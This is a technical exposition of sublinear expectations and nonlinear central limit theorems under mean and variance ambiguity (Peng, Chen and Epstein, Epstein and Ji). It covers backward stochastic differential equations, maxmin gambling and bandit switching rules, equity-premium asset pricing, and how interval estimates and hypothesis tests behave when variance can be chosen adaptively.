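G depends on which means and variances can occur together. Suppose each period is either calm, with X having variance 1 and Y having mean 1, or turbulent, with X having variance 4 and Y having mean −1. Then G(p, a) = max(p + ½a, −p + 2a). Let ξ and ζ be the joint limits of the two sums, given by Peng's theorem for vectors. The upper expectation of ξ² + ζ is G(1, 2) = max(2, 3) = 3. If either mean could occur with either variance, the upper expectation would be 4 + 1 = 5.

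With this scaling, each term of the sum equals (X_i + Y_i/√n)/√n, so the theorem describes W_n when the mean interval of a single term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This is a reasonable approximation when the uncertainty about the mean of the total is comparable to the noise. For example, if each of 10,000 terms has standard deviation 1 and a mean between −0.005 and 0.005, then W_n has noise with standard deviation 1 and a mean between −0.5 and 0.5.

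### Deviations from each model's own mean

Peng's theorem assumes that each term comes already divided into two parts, but an observer usually sees a single number X_i. Chen and Epstein make the division separately within each model. They assume the following:

- The set of models is rectangular, and all models agree on which histories are possible.
- After every history, the conditional mean of the next term has lowest value μ̲ and highest value μ̄.
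- The conditional variance is the same known number σ² > 0 under every model and after every history.
- Rare large values contribute a negligible share of the variance (the Lindeberg condition).

For a model Q, let m_i again be the mean of X_i given the earlier results, and define

T_n = (1/n)·ΣX_i + (1/√n)·Σ(X_i − m_i)/σ.

The first part resembles an average of the conditional means, which the opponent can vary within the mean interval. The second part is noise with mean zero and variance 1. The theorem states that the largest expected value of φ(T_n) over the set converges to u(1, 0), where

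u_t = ½u_xx + max { μu_x : μ̲ ≤ μ ≤ μ̄ }, u(0, x) = φ(x).

This is Peng's equation when the variance is known to be 1. The theorem covers continuous φ with finite limits at ±∞ and extends to indicators of intervals.

T_n depends on the model as well as on the results, because each model subtracts its own mean. For the three-outcome trial, σ is about 0.671, and a single result contributes these amounts to the sum of (X_i − m_i)/σ:

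| Result | Probability, favourable law | Contribution | Probability, unfavourable law | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.6 | 0.745 | 0.1 | 2.236 |
| Neutral | 0.3 | −0.745 | 0.3 | 0.745 |
| Failure | 0.1 | −2.236 | 0.6 | −0.745 |

Under each law the contributions have mean 0 and variance 1.

For the same reason, mixtures of laws now cause problems. An equal mixture of the two laws has mean 0 and variance 0.7, which violates the assumption of a known variance. Adding mixtures would also add new versions of T_n, centred on means between −0.5 and 0.5.

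The proof again follows the solution of the equation from one trial to the next. The noise contributes ½u_xx/n and the conditional mean contributes m_i·u_x/n. By rectangularity, the opponent can choose the highest mean wherever u_x is positive and the lowest wherever it is negative, which produces the maximum in the equation. If μ̄ = −μ̲ = κ, the maximum equals κ|u_x|, which has a corner where u_x = 0. Chen and Epstein therefore replace |u_x| with the smooth function √(u_x² + ε²) − ε and let ε tend to zero at the end.

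### A backward equation for the limit

Chen and Epstein define the limit through a backward stochastic differential equation. An ordinary stochastic differential equation starts from a known value today. A backward one fixes the value at the end, here φ(B_1) for a standard Brownian motion B, and determines its value Y_t at earlier times:

Y_t = φ(B_1) + ∫g(Z_s) ds − ∫Z_s dB_s,

where both integrals run from t to 1. Y_t can depend only on the path up to time t, although φ(B_1) is unknown until time 1. A second unknown process, Z, makes this possible. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit solutions for a class of nonlinear backward stochastic differential equations*, recall the basic result of Pardoux and Peng from 1990: if φ(B_1) has a finite second moment and the function g, called the generator, is Lipschitz with g(0) = 0, there is exactly one solution pair (Y, Z).

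If g = 0, taking expectations given the path up to time t removes the last integral, so Y_t is the ordinary conditional expectation of φ(B_1). Z_t measures how strongly Y_t responds to a small movement in B. If g(z) = μz, Y_t is the conditional expectation of φ(B_1) when B has constant drift μ from time t on. For example, if φ(x) = x, then Z_t = 1 and Y_t = B_t + μ(1 − t).

For the central limit theorem, the generator is

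g(z) = max { μz : μ̲ ≤ μ ≤ μ̄ }.

At each moment, the opponent picks the drift that raises the value most. Y_0 is the g-expectation of φ(B_1), which equals μ̄ when φ(x) = x and −μ̲ when φ(x) = −x.

The backward equation and the partial differential equation give the same answer. If u solves the partial differential equation and is smooth enough to apply Itô's formula, then Y_t = u(1 − t, B_t) and Z_t = u_x(1 − t, B_t) solve the backward equation. Z is therefore the slope of u along the path, and its sign determines the worst drift. The backward equation also works when the final value depends on the whole path, where a function of time and current position would not be enough.

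### The worst drift for an interval

If φ is increasing, u is increasing at all times, so the opponent always uses μ̄ and the limit is the expected value of φ under the normal law N(μ̄, 1). If φ is decreasing, the limit is its expected value under N(μ̲, 1). A maxmin decision maker with an increasing utility function therefore uses the lowest drift throughout, whether or not they are risk-averse.

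The indicator of an interval [−h, h] increases and then decreases, so the worst drift depends on the path's position. Suppose the drift can be anything from −κ to κ. To maximise the probability that the path ends inside the interval, the opponent pushes it towards the midpoint, with drift κ when the path is below 0 and −κ when it is above.

Chen and colleagues prove that the switch occurs exactly at the midpoint for any function that is symmetric about a point and decreases with distance from it. The equation does not change if we reflect the line about that point, so its unique solution is symmetric and has slope zero there. To the right of the midpoint, the slope solves its own linear equation. It starts at zero or below and stays at zero on the boundary, so it can never become positive.

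If the drift interval is not centred on zero, the switching point moves. With time t left, it is the midpoint of the target minus t(μ̄ + μ̲)/2. A path that starts there with the average of the two extreme drifts ends, on average, at the midpoint.

Knowing the worst drift leads to a closed form. With a time t still to go and the path at x, the highest probability of ending in [−h, h] is

u(t, x) = Φ((h + κt − |x|)/√t) − e^(−2κh)·Φ((κt − h − |x|)/√t).

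We can check this. For x > 0, the first term is the probability that a path with constant drift −κ ends below h, and the second contains the probability that the same path ends below −h. Both therefore solve u_t = ½u_xx − κu_x. At x = 0 the slopes of the two terms cancel, and for x > 0 the total slope is negative, so −κu_x equals κ|u_x|, matching the equation. As t falls to 0, u approaches the indicator of the interval. Under any other drift rule, the expected rate of change of u along the path is μu_x − κ|u_x|, which is never positive, so no rule gives a higher probability.

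For the lowest probability, the opponent pushes away from the midpoint, and the formula holds with −κ in place of κ. Take h = 1.96 and κ = 0.5, with the path starting at 0 at time 0. The two probabilities are

- upper: Φ(2.46) − e^(−1.96)·Φ(−1.46) = 0.9931 − 0.1409·0.0721 = 0.983,
- lower: Φ(1.46) − e^(1.96)·Φ(−2.46) = 0.9279 − 7.099·0.0069 = 0.879.

The probability of ending inside the interval is 0.950 without drift and Φ(1.46) − Φ(−2.46) = 0.921 with a constant drift of 0.5. The upper probability of ending outside the interval is 12.1%, compared with 7.9% under the worst constant drift.

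| Quantity | Lower expectation | Range under constant drifts | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| indicator of −1.96 ≤ B_1 ≤ 1.96 | 0.879 | 0.921 to 0.950 | 0.983 |
| indicator of B_1 > 1.96 | 0.007 | 0.007 to 0.072 | 0.072 |
| B_1² | 0.58 | 1 to 1.25 | 1.67 |

The second row shows no difference because the indicator of a one-sided event is monotone. For the square, the opponent again switches at 0, pushing the path outwards to raise the expectation and inwards to lower it. (Chen and Epstein's theorem does not cover the square directly, because it is unbounded.)

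Adding the upper probabilities of the two tails gives 14.4%, well above the 12.1% for ending outside. When only the variance was uncertain, doubling the one-sided value gave almost exactly the two-sided value. High volatility makes both tails more likely, but an upward drift makes the upper tail more likely and the lower tail less likely.

The formula also gives the range of probabilities at intermediate times. If the path is at 1.5 when half the time remains, the probability of ending inside is between 0.617 and 0.842, compared with 0.742 without drift.

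### Where the switching comes from

In the product set, the conditional means are a fixed list of numbers, so the opponent cannot respond to the path's position, and only the list's average affects the limit of T_n. In the three-outcome example, this average can be close to any number from −0.5 to 0.5. The limits for the product set are therefore the two ends of the range under constant drifts, which are 0.921 and 0.950 for the interval. Chen and Epstein point out that their theorem fails for this set.

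They also show that without the sample average, the remaining part of T_n, (1/√n)·Σ(X_i − m_i)/σ, converges to a standard normal variable, even without rectangularity. Under each model, the deviations X_i − m_i have mean zero and known variance, so a martingale version of the classical central limit theorem applies. The opponent can choose among the means, but m_i is the mean under the chosen model, so subtracting it removes the effect of that choice. Uncertainty about the mean therefore affects the limit only through the sample average, where it is scaled by 1/n.

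T_n depends on an unknown model, which limits its use. So for an interval centred on 0, Chen and Epstein replace m_i with a number that an observer can compute from earlier results. In the example, this number is 0.5 if the running value of the statistic is at most 0, and −0.5 otherwise. The upper probability that the new statistic ends in [−1.96, 1.96] still converges to 0.983.

The opponent cannot exploit the replacement. Suppose the statistic is below 0 and the opponent uses the unfavourable law. The observer subtracts 0.5 from a result with mean −0.5, so the statistic falls on average by about 1/(σ√n), away from the interval's midpoint and by far more than the drift terms of order 1/n could recover. The opponent does best to match the observer's centring, which also gives the worst drift in the limit. Chen and Epstein build a hypothesis test on this statistic. Fang and colleagues earlier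 used a similar rule in a law of large numbers, where the slope of φ at the running value determines which mean to subtract.

### Uncertain drift and uncertain volatility

Here the opponent chooses a drift according to the slope of u, whereas in the G-heat equation the opponent chooses a volatility according to the curvature of u. One reference measure can serve for all the drift models, which is impossible when the volatility is uncertain.

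By Girsanov's theorem, we can turn a standard Brownian motion into one with drift θ_s by reweighting its paths, without moving any of them. The weight of a path up to time 1 is

exp(∫θ_s dB_s − ½∫θ_s² ds).

If the drift stays within a bounded interval, this weight is positive for almost every path and has mean 1. The same events then have probability zero under every model, so "almost surely" means the same thing under all of them. The g-expectation is the largest expected value over the reweighted measures.

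Drift is also harder to learn from data than volatility. Sampling a path more finely between time 0 and time 1 reveals its volatility, but adds nothing to what B_1 shows about a constant drift. For drifts of 0.5 and −0.5, the ratio of the two weights is e^(B_1), so if the path ends at 2, the evidence favours the positive drift by about 7.4 to 1. A longer record would eventually identify a constant drift, since B_T/T estimates it with a standard error of 1/√T. But if the drift can change at any time, even a long record does not narrow the range of values it can take next.

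Drift uncertainty therefore matters most to people who cannot avoid exposure to it. The option seller in the previous section could ignore the asset's drift because trading the asset offset it. Chen and colleagues apply their interval formula to a contract that pays 1 if a share price ends within a given range, in a setting where such a hedge is incomplete. The upper and lower g-expectations then give the highest and lowest prices over the set of pricing models.

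## What do the limit theorems tell a decision maker who faces many gambles?

A casino has two slot machines. On each play, the first wins or loses 1 with equal probability, and the second wins or loses 2 with equal probability. If the machine can change after every play, the possible laws of a long session form the adaptive set, and the largest expected value of φ(W_n) tends to the G-normal upper expectation of φ. Its interpretation depends on who picks the machine. If the casino picks by an unknown rule, a cautious gambler looks at the lowest expected utility, which is −Ê[−u(W_n)]. If the gambler picks, the largest expected utility is what the gambler achieves by choosing machines optimally, and there is no ambiguity.

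### When somebody else picks the machine

Suppose the casino divides every stake by √n, so that the session pays W_n. A risk-averse maxmin gambler then values a long session as if every play used the second machine. If the gambler's utility is u(x) = −e^(−ax), where a > 0 measures risk aversion, the payoff σZ has the same expected utility as a sure loss of aσ²/2. With a = 0.1, the gambler would pay up to 0.2 to avoid the session, but only 0.05 if they knew that every play used the first machine.

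For a convex payoff, the first machine is the worst case. Epstein and Ji (2013) illustrate this in *Ambiguous Volatility and Asset Pricing in Continuous Time* with a straddle, a pair of options that pays the distance between a final price and a fixed strike price. With a strike of 0, it pays |W_n|. A maxmin buyer with linear utility fears low volatility and so pays at most about 0.80, while a seller with the same beliefs asks for at least 1.60 for fear of high volatility.

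A bet that pays 1 if W_n is positive has a lower expectation of about 1/3 and an upper expectation of about 2/3. A maxmin gambler with linear utility therefore buys it at prices below 1/3, sells it at prices above 2/3, and does neither in between. The digital option discussed earlier had the same two prices because of the cost of hedging, but this gambler cannot hedge, so the gap comes only from caution.

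The gap also depends on the adaptive set. If the casino fixes the order of the machines in advance, the probability of finishing ahead tends to 0.5 for every order, and the gambler trades at almost any price other than 0.5. Refusing to buy at 0.4 makes sense if the casino can watch the score and change the machine in response, but it is harder to defend if the order is fixed.

Repeating a bet doesn't necessarily make it more attractive. Chen, Epstein and Zhang (2024), in *Approximate Optimality and the Risk/Reward Tradeoff in a Class of Bandit Problems*, recall a fallacy that Paul Samuelson identified in 1963: people who reject a single favourable bet accept a long series of them and cite the law of large numbers. For exponential utility, we can extend his point to maxmin. Peng independence gives

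Ê[e^(−aS_n)] = (Ê[e^(−aX₁)])ⁿ,

so the total S_n of n bets is better than nothing exactly when one bet is. If the mean is uncertain, repetition can even make things worse. Suppose a coin has a probability of heads between 0.45 and 0.55. A maxmin gambler with linear utility refuses to stake 1 at even odds on either side, since the worst mean is −0.1. Over 10,000 such bets, the worst mean is −1,000, while the standard deviation is only about 100.

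### When the gambler picks the machine

Now suppose the gambler knows exactly how both machines work and chooses one before each play. This is a bandit problem, and each machine is an arm. Every strategy produces one probability law for the results. Chen and colleagues point out that maximising over strategies is the same as taking a supremum over these laws. They also show that the set of laws is rectangular, because a gambler can follow one strategy after some histories and another after others. The earlier objection to including models in which a coin seems to remember its past does not apply here, because the gambler creates the dependence on the past.

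If the only prize is for finishing ahead, the gambler should play the second machine when behind or level and the first when ahead. As the number of plays grows, the chance of finishing ahead with this strategy approaches two thirds, compared with half for any order of machines fixed in advance and one third when an opponent picks the machines. The advantage already exists with four plays, where working backwards from the last play gives a best chance of 56% and no fixed order gives more than 50%.

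Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Their gambler judges W_n against a reference point c, using the utility function

- φ(x) = φ₁(x − c) for x ≥ c,
- φ(x) = −(1/θ)·φ₁(θ(c − x)) for x < c.

The function φ₁ is smooth, bounded, increasing and concave, with φ₁(0) = 0, so the gambler is risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses. The parameter θ < 1 measures loss aversion. The theorem requires θ = σ̲/σ̄, which is ½ in our casino. If c = 0, then for every x the gambler is indifferent between not betting and a bet with a 2/3 chance of winning x and a 1/3 chance of losing 2x, but prefers not betting to an even chance of winning or losing x.

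The theorem allows any finite number of machines with finitely many possible results. All must have the same mean, taken to be zero, and the largest and smallest variances on offer must be σ̄² and σ̲² after every history. (Chen and colleagues also require every result to be possible on every machine. Our machines violate this, but Peng's theorem gives the same limit.) For c = 0, the largest expected utility converges to the expected value of φ under the density

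- (2σ̄/(σ̄ + σ̲)) times the N(0, σ̲²) density for gains,
- (2σ̲/(σ̄ + σ̲)) times the N(0, σ̄²) density for losses.

In our casino, the gambler wins |Z| with probability 2/3 and loses 2|Z| with probability 1/3. This is a mixture of the gambles that are exactly as good as not playing, so the whole session is worth 0. A gambler who had to stay with one machine would prefer not to play.

For other reference points, the session can be better or worse than a sure payoff of 0. The table gives the expected utilities for φ₁(x) = 1 − e^(−x).

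| Reference point c | Sure payoff of 0 | First machine only | Second machine only | Best switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.632 | 0.470 | 0.256 | 0.481 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.062 | −0.145 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.787 | −0.676 | −0.582 | −0.512 |

A gambler with c = 1 regards a payoff of 0 as a loss, and so prefers even the second machine alone to not playing. A gambler with c = −1 regards 0 as a gain and prefers to keep it.

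If c = 0, the gambler does nearly as well as possible in any long session by playing the high-variance machine when behind or level and the low-variance machine when ahead. For any other c, the gambler compares the running total with c√n, so must know the number of plays, n, in advance.

Under the first rule, the ratio of the probability of playing the high-variance machine at stage n to that of playing the low-variance one tends to σ̲/σ̄. In our casino, the gambler therefore plays the second, high-variance machine about a third of the time on average. High variance moves the total out of any region faster, so the total stays for less time in the region where the gambler plays that machine.

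The player never stops switching machines, even though there is nothing to learn. In most bandit problems, players switch to learn which machine is better and eventually settle on one. Chen and colleagues show that the total stays on one side of zero from a given play onwards with probability at most σ̄/(σ̄ + σ̲), which is 2/3 in our casino. That probability is actually zero, because a sum of bounded steps with mean zero and variances above a positive bound makes unlimited swings in both directions.

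### What the bandit result depends on

As in the earlier sketch of Peng's theorem, the effect of a single play on expected utility is nearly linear in the play's variance, so adding a third machine that wins or loses 1.5 would not change the limiting value. That value also doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions or on how results are related over time.

The gambler doesn't need to know which machine is which. Suppose each machine pays 1, −1 or 0, with wins and losses equally likely. One machine has a 20% chance of a nonzero result and the other 80%, so the ratio of their standard deviations is again 1 to 2. A nonzero result quadruples the odds that the machine just played is the 80% one, and a zero divides them by 4. Chen and colleagues show that, for c = 0, acting on current beliefs at every play is nearly optimal, without deliberate experiments.

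They treat this as a case of their general theorem, but it violates one of the assumptions. At even odds, both machines have a variance of 0.5 from the gambler's point of view, so the extreme variances are not yet 0.2 and 0.8. The conclusion still holds because every play gives information about both machines. The gambler therefore makes only finitely many mistakes, and their effect on W_n disappears after division by √n.

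Dividing by √n is an assumption. If utility depended on the average S_n/n instead, every strategy would have the same limiting value, φ(0), and the theorem would give no reason to prefer one. Chen and colleagues say that they know of no axioms or evidence that would settle how people weigh long streams of payoffs. Under their scaling, a win of 100 in a session of 10,000 plays counts as much as a win of 10 in a session of 100. When c = 0, the exact scale matters less than it seems to, because replacing φ₁(x) with φ₁(kx), for any fixed k > 0, changes neither the rule nor the limiting value of 0.

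The condition θ = σ̲/σ̄ is harder to justify because it ties the gambler's taste to the machines on offer. To see what happens without it, we keep c = 0 and write λ for the gambler's own value of 1/θ. The disutility of losing x is λφ₁(x/λ), which increases with λ because φ₁ is concave. If λ is greater than σ̄/σ̲, in the limit every strategy is worse than not playing. If λ is smaller, the rule of switching at zero has a positive value. For example, if λ = 2 and the second machine wins or loses 3 instead of 2, the rule is worth 0.063 with the exponential φ₁ used in the table. But the best switching point then generally moves with the number of plays left, and the simple density no longer describes the limit.

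### Trading risk against reward

So far both machines have had the same mean. In their 2024 paper, Chen and colleagues let both the means and the variances differ between machines. The payoff distributions are known, and payoffs are independent across plays. The gambler's utility u(x, y) depends on the average payoff x and on y, which is the sum of the payoffs' deviations from their conditional means, divided by √n. With this scaling, neither the mean nor the variance dominates as n grows. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their utility lacks an axiomatic foundation.

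Let machine k have mean μ_k and variance σ_k². The largest expected utility converges to v(1, 0, 0), where

v_t = max over k of { μ_k v_x + ½σ_k² v_yy }, v(0, x, y) = u(x, y).

This resembles Peng's equation for two scales, but here the gambler picks the pair of mean and variance. The expression in braces is linear in that pair, so adding a machine whose pair is a weighted average of other machines' pairs does not change the limit.

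Suppose a gambler can play a safe machine with mean 0 and variance 1 or a bold machine with mean 0.3 and variance 4. Moving from safe to bold adds 0.1 of mean per unit of added variance. The gambler's local risk aversion, −½u_yy/u_x, is the extra mean that compensates for one more unit of variance. Chen and colleagues prove that if u is twice differentiable and increasing in x, playing only the bold machine is asymptotically optimal when local risk aversion never exceeds 0.1, and playing only the safe machine is asymptotically optimal when it never falls below 0.1.

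With the mean-variance utility x − αy², the local risk aversion is always α, so switching never helps. Chen and colleagues compare this utility with one that penalises only negative values of y and another that applies a fixed penalty α whenever y is negative. The table gives the limiting values.

| Utility | Bold only | Safe only | Bold if y > 0, otherwise safe | Bold if y < 0, otherwise safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
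| x − αy² | 0.3 − 4α | −α | 0.1 − 2α | 0.1 − 2α |
| x − αy², penalty only if y < 0 | 0.3 − 2α | −0.5α | 0.1 − 0.67α | 0.1 − 1.33α |
| x − α if y < 0, otherwise x | 0.3 − 0.5α | −0.5α | 0.1 − 0.67α | 0.1 − 0.33α |

In the second row, either machine alone gives −0.1 at α = 0.2, but playing boldly only when y is positive gives −0.033. Chen and colleagues prove that neither machine alone is optimal for α between 0.133 and 0.6. We can extend this to every α above 0.1 by considering the end of the session. A gambler who is then far ahead can take the higher mean with almost no risk of finishing behind. One who is far behind will almost certainly finish behind, so each unit of variance incurs the full penalty α, which exceeds the 0.1 of extra mean that the bold machine gives in return.

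For the fixed penalty, Chen and colleagues show that the safe machine alone is never optimal, and that the bold machine alone is not optimal if α exceeds 1.2. As before, considering the end of the session gives a stronger result: the bold machine alone is not optimal for any positive α. A gambler who is narrowly ahead near the end can reduce the chance of slipping behind by briefly switching to the safe machine, which lowers the mean very little.

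### Maxmin utility with an uncertain drift

In economic applications, people usually consume over time instead of receiving one payment at the end. If the set of models is rectangular, they can still find their maxmin value by working backwards, adding each date's utility to the discounted value of the future.

Chen and Epstein (2002), in *Ambiguity, Risk, and Asset Returns in Continuous Time*, developed a continuous-time version, in which news arrives through a Brownian motion B whose drift can be anything from −κ to κ at each moment. For consumption c_s, utility function u and discount rate β, the value V_t of consumption from time t to T solves

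V_t = ∫(u(c_s) − βV_s − κ|Z_s|) ds − ∫Z_s dB_s,

with both integrals from t to T. This is a backward equation like the one in the previous section, with κ|Z| as the cost of the worst drift. The paper also allows more general utilities, which separate a person's attitude to risk from their willingness to shift consumption over time.

If consumption grows at an average rate m with constant volatility s, and the person's relative risk aversion is R, the value depends on

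m − ½Rs² − κs.

The deduction for risk is quadratic in the volatility s, but the deduction for ambiguity is linear. With s = 2% a year, R = 5 and κ = 0.3, risk lowers growth by 0.1 percentage points and ambiguity lowers it by 0.6. Halving the volatility would cut the deduction for risk by three quarters but the deduction for ambiguity only by half.

The same two terms appear in asset prices. In the simplest case, with constant growth and volatility, an asset whose return moves exactly with consumption earns an excess return of Rs + κ per unit of its own volatility. Suppose shares have an excess return of 6% and a volatility of 15%, a ratio of 0.4. If s = 2%, matching this ratio without ambiguity requires R = 20, which most economists consider implausibly high. With κ = 0.3, R = 5 is enough. Chen and Epstein suggest that ambiguity could therefore explain part of the equity premium puzzle,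 the difficulty of explaining the high average return on shares by risk aversion alone. A κ of 0.3 is not obviously extreme, because even if the drift were constant, its estimate would still have a standard error of 0.15 after about 44 years.

An investor who is certain that the worst model in the set is true could produce the same prices. Chen and Epstein accept this but argue that the two explanations differ outside the market. Economists judge whether a value of R is plausible partly by asking people about gambles with known odds, where ambiguity plays no role. Ambiguity aversion also explains other behaviour, including the Ellsberg choices, whereas mistaken beliefs would have to be explained separately in each setting.

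Ambiguity also affects how much people invest. In this example, an investor with R = 5 who faces fixed prices would put 53% of their wealth into shares if there were no ambiguity, but 13% if κ were 0.3. If κ were 0.4 or more, they would hold no shares. Chen and Epstein mention that investors may hold so few foreign shares because they find them more ambiguous than domestic ones.

### Maxmin utility with an uncertain volatility

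Epstein and Ji extend the model to uncertain volatility. One of their reasons is that experts may propose two volatility models that fit past data about equally well. An investor need not be certain that either is right, and can instead allow any volatility between the two predictions at each moment. With uncertainty about volatility alone, the value of future consumption is

V_t = −Ê_t[−∫(u(c_s) − βV_s) ds],

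where the integral again runs from t to T and Ê_t is the upper expectation given the path up to time t. If the volatility interval is fixed, this is a conditional G-expectation.

Updating is difficult because models with different volatilities differ in which paths are possible. The observed path may have had probability zero under some of the models, and Bayes' rule doesn't define an update for those. Epstein and Ji solve this by requiring each model to specify a volatility after every history, including histories that are impossible under that model. Their 2011 paper, *Ambiguous Volatility, Possibility and Utility in Continuous Time*, constructs the utility rigorously without relying on a single underlying probability space.

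This disagreement also weakens dynamic consistency. Suppose a person's worst model has the highest volatility throughout, and someone offers them a bonus that is paid only if realised volatility turns out to be low. Under the worst model the bonus is never paid, so at the start they are indifferent to the offer. If volatility turns out to be low, they strictly prefer to have it. They never choose a plan that looks worse at every later point, but they can pass up one that later proves strictly better.

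Epstein and Ji show that a wider volatility interval widens the range of option prices that hedging arguments allow. To obtain a single price, they introduce a representative consumer whose preferences determine prices in equilibrium. The volatility implied by option prices can then exceed the volatility that later occurs, as researchers often observe in real markets.

The mechanism is clearest when log consumption has no drift and its volatility lies between σ̲ and σ̄. If R is above 1, the worst model has volatility σ̄ throughout, and prices reflect this model even if actual volatility is lower. If R is between 0 and 1, the worst model has volatility σ̲, because higher volatility also raises average consumption in this specification.

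Drift and volatility can also be uncertain together. In one of Epstein and Ji's examples, an increase of z in the drift comes with an increase of 2z/γ in the variance, for a known γ. For a person who subtracts ½R from the drift per unit of variance, the worst case is the high end of this range if R > γ and the low end if R < γ. The gambler with mean-variance utility compared the safe and bold machines in the same way, but to find the best pair of drift and variance instead of the worst.

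### Which links are theorems?

Epstein and Ji motivate both continuous-time models with a sequence of urns, each holding a total of 100 balls that may be red, green or yellow. A path rises by √h when a red ball is drawn, falls by √h when a green one is drawn and stays level when a yellow one is drawn, where h is the length of a period. If there are no yellow balls and the proportion of red lies between ½ − ½κ√h and ½ + ½κ√h, the drift per unit of time is uncertain, but the variance is almost exactly known. If each urn has equal numbers of red and green balls and at most 20 yellow ones, the drift is zero and the variance per unit of time lies between 0.8 and 1.

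When volatility is uncertain, limit theorems prove the link between the urn model and the continuous model. Epstein and Ji cite a result by Yuan, and the theorems of Zhang and of Dolinsky and colleagues also apply. If a person's total discounted utility is a bounded continuous function of the path, its maxmin value in the urn model converges to its value at time 0 in the continuous model as the periods become shorter.

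When the drift is uncertain, Peng's theorem with two scales covers payoffs that depend only on the end point. Chen and Epstein's 2020 theorem connects the same limit to the backward equation, but no one could receive its statistic as a payoff, because it subtracts a mean that varies from model to model. Epstein and Ji describe the convergence of the drift urns as a minor variation of Donsker's theorem.

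None of these theorems covers the asset-pricing results, because none shows that later values V_t, the more general utilities, optimal portfolios or equilibrium prices converge to their continuous-time counterparts as the market's periods shorten. Chen and Epstein build their model directly in continuous time and use the discrete version as a guide. They prove their division of the equity premium into risk and ambiguity only for the continuous model. It is so far only an analogy for a long series of separate gambles.

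## Can the uncertainty be estimated from data and used in tests?

The limit theorems take the mean and variance intervals as given, but statisticians usually have to estimate them from data. This is difficult because a single sequence of observations comes from only one model in the set. In the three-outcome trial described earlier, the mean is 0.5 under the favourable law and −0.5 under the unfavourable one. If the unfavourable law governs every trial, the data provide no evidence of the favourable one.

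Data can therefore show that an interval is too narrow, but not that it is too wide. Suppose a test rejects the mean interval [−1, 1] at most 5% of the time under every model that this interval allows. These include every model with means between −0.5 and 0.5, so if [−0.5, 0.5] is the correct interval, the test still rejects [−1, 1] at most 5% of the time, however many observations there are.

### The largest and smallest block averages

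Fang and colleagues describe a method that Jin and Peng proposed in 2016. We split the data into k blocks of n consecutive observations and average each block. The largest average estimates μ̄, and the smallest estimates μ̲. If the mean is known to be zero, applying the same method to the squared observations gives an interval for the variance.

By the law of large numbers, the average of a long block behaves almost like a number that an opponent picks freely from the mean interval. Peng and colleagues cite a theorem of Jin and Peng showing that, in the idealised case where this is exactly true, the largest average is the largest unbiased estimator of μ̄. An estimator is unbiased here if its upper expectation equals μ̄ whatever the mean interval is. To see why no unbiased estimator can be larger, suppose the averages are x₁, …, x_k and the mean interval runs exactly from the smallest to the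 largest. Some model in the set produces these averages with certainty, so the estimator's value at x₁, …, x_k cannot exceed its upper expectation, which is μ̄, the largest x.

This kind of unbiasedness is a weak requirement. The average of the first block alone also satisfies it, because the opponent could pick μ̄ for that block.

Fang and colleagues bound how far the estimate of μ̄ can overshoot:

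Ê[((estimate − μ̄)⁺)²] ≤ Ck/n,

where C depends only on the mean interval and the largest variance. The squared overshoot of the largest average is at most the sum of the squared overshoots of all k averages, and each of these has an upper expectation of at most C/n. By the short argument in the section on uncertain means, C can be the largest variance itself, which is 0.45 in the example. The same bound holds for the lower end.

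Shorter blocks make the estimates noisier. Suppose the same law governs all 10,000 trials, so the mean never changes. With 10 blocks of 1,000 trials, the largest and smallest block averages still differ by about 0.07 on average. With 100 blocks of 100, they differ by about 0.34. Longer blocks reduce this noise but can hide real changes. If the two laws alternate from one trial to the next, every long block has an average near 0, and the estimated interval shrinks towards a point.

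The bound does not limit how far the estimate can fall below μ̄, and no bound can do so without further assumptions. If the unfavourable law governs every trial, the estimate of μ̄ is close to −0.5 instead of 0.5, and more data does not help. The method finds both ends of the interval only if the mean is at its highest for nearly all of some block and at its lowest for nearly all of another. Whether that is plausible depends on what we know about the source of the data. Even then, a forecaster must assume that the future will stay within the range of the past.

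### Choosing the variance to get a significant result

Uncertainty about the variance can also invalidate a standard test. Suppose an experimenter tests whether observations have mean zero and will report a positive effect if W_n exceeds 1.645σ̄. If the observations are independent with variances of at most σ̄², the false-positive rate is at most 5% for large n. But Peng and Zhou point out that an experimenter who can choose the variance of each observation after seeing the earlier ones can do better. By the tail formula for the G-normal distribution, the highest achievable rate tends to

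5% · 2σ̄/(σ̄ + σ̲).

This is 6.7% if σ̄ is twice σ̲ and approaches 10% as σ̲ falls to zero. The experimenter follows the switching rule behind that formula and uses the critical value for the whole sample as the threshold.

Peng and Zhou give the example of an economist who surveys people of different ages about their incomes, which vary more among older people. If the economist uses the results so far to decide whom to interview next, the choice of age also determines the variance of the next observation. The order of the interviews can therefore matter even though the analysis controls for age.

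In practice the experimenter would use a t-test, which estimates the variance from the data. Peng and Zhou simulated a two-sided 5% t-test a million times, with standard deviations between 0.8 and 1. A simple switching rule produced false positives in 5.65% of samples of 20 observations and 5.89% of samples of 200, compared with 5.56% from the formula. The distribution of the t-statistic looked normal except near the critical values, so a reader of the published data would have little chance of noticing the switching.

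For the t-test, the formula is only a lower bound on what the experimenter can achieve, and the 10% ceiling does not apply. If σ̲ = 0, the experimenter can wait until the sum is 1.645 of its own estimated standard deviations above zero, then add only zeros. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the sum eventually reaches this threshold with probability 1, so the false-positive rate approaches 100% as the planned sample grows. This has the same effect as stopping an experiment when the result looks good, even though the experimenter collects the full number of observations.

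If σ̄ is known, raising the critical value of the one-sided test from 1.645σ̄ to 1.96σ̄ keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% in the limit, whatever σ̲ is.

### A location parameter with ambiguous errors

Chen and Epstein propose a test for data of the form X_i = θ + Y_i, where θ is the quantity of interest. The errors Y_i have known variance σ², but their means can be anywhere in [−κ, κ] and can vary with the earlier results, whereas statisticians usually assume that the errors have mean zero. The test uses the statistic from the limit theorem for uncertain means, in which the observer subtracts a mean computed from earlier results.

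To test a value θ₀, let r_i = X_i − θ₀, and start a running total at 0. Each observation adds

- r_i/n + (r_i − κ)/(σ√n) if the total so far is at most 0,
- r_i/n + (r_i + κ)/(σ√n) if it is above 0.

The test accepts θ₀ if the final total lies in [−h, h]. Chen and Epstein also allow intervals that are not centred on 0, and write the condition as an interval for θ that must contain θ₀. But the observer subtracts the means θ₀ + κ and θ₀ − κ, so the total must be recomputed for each value of θ₀.

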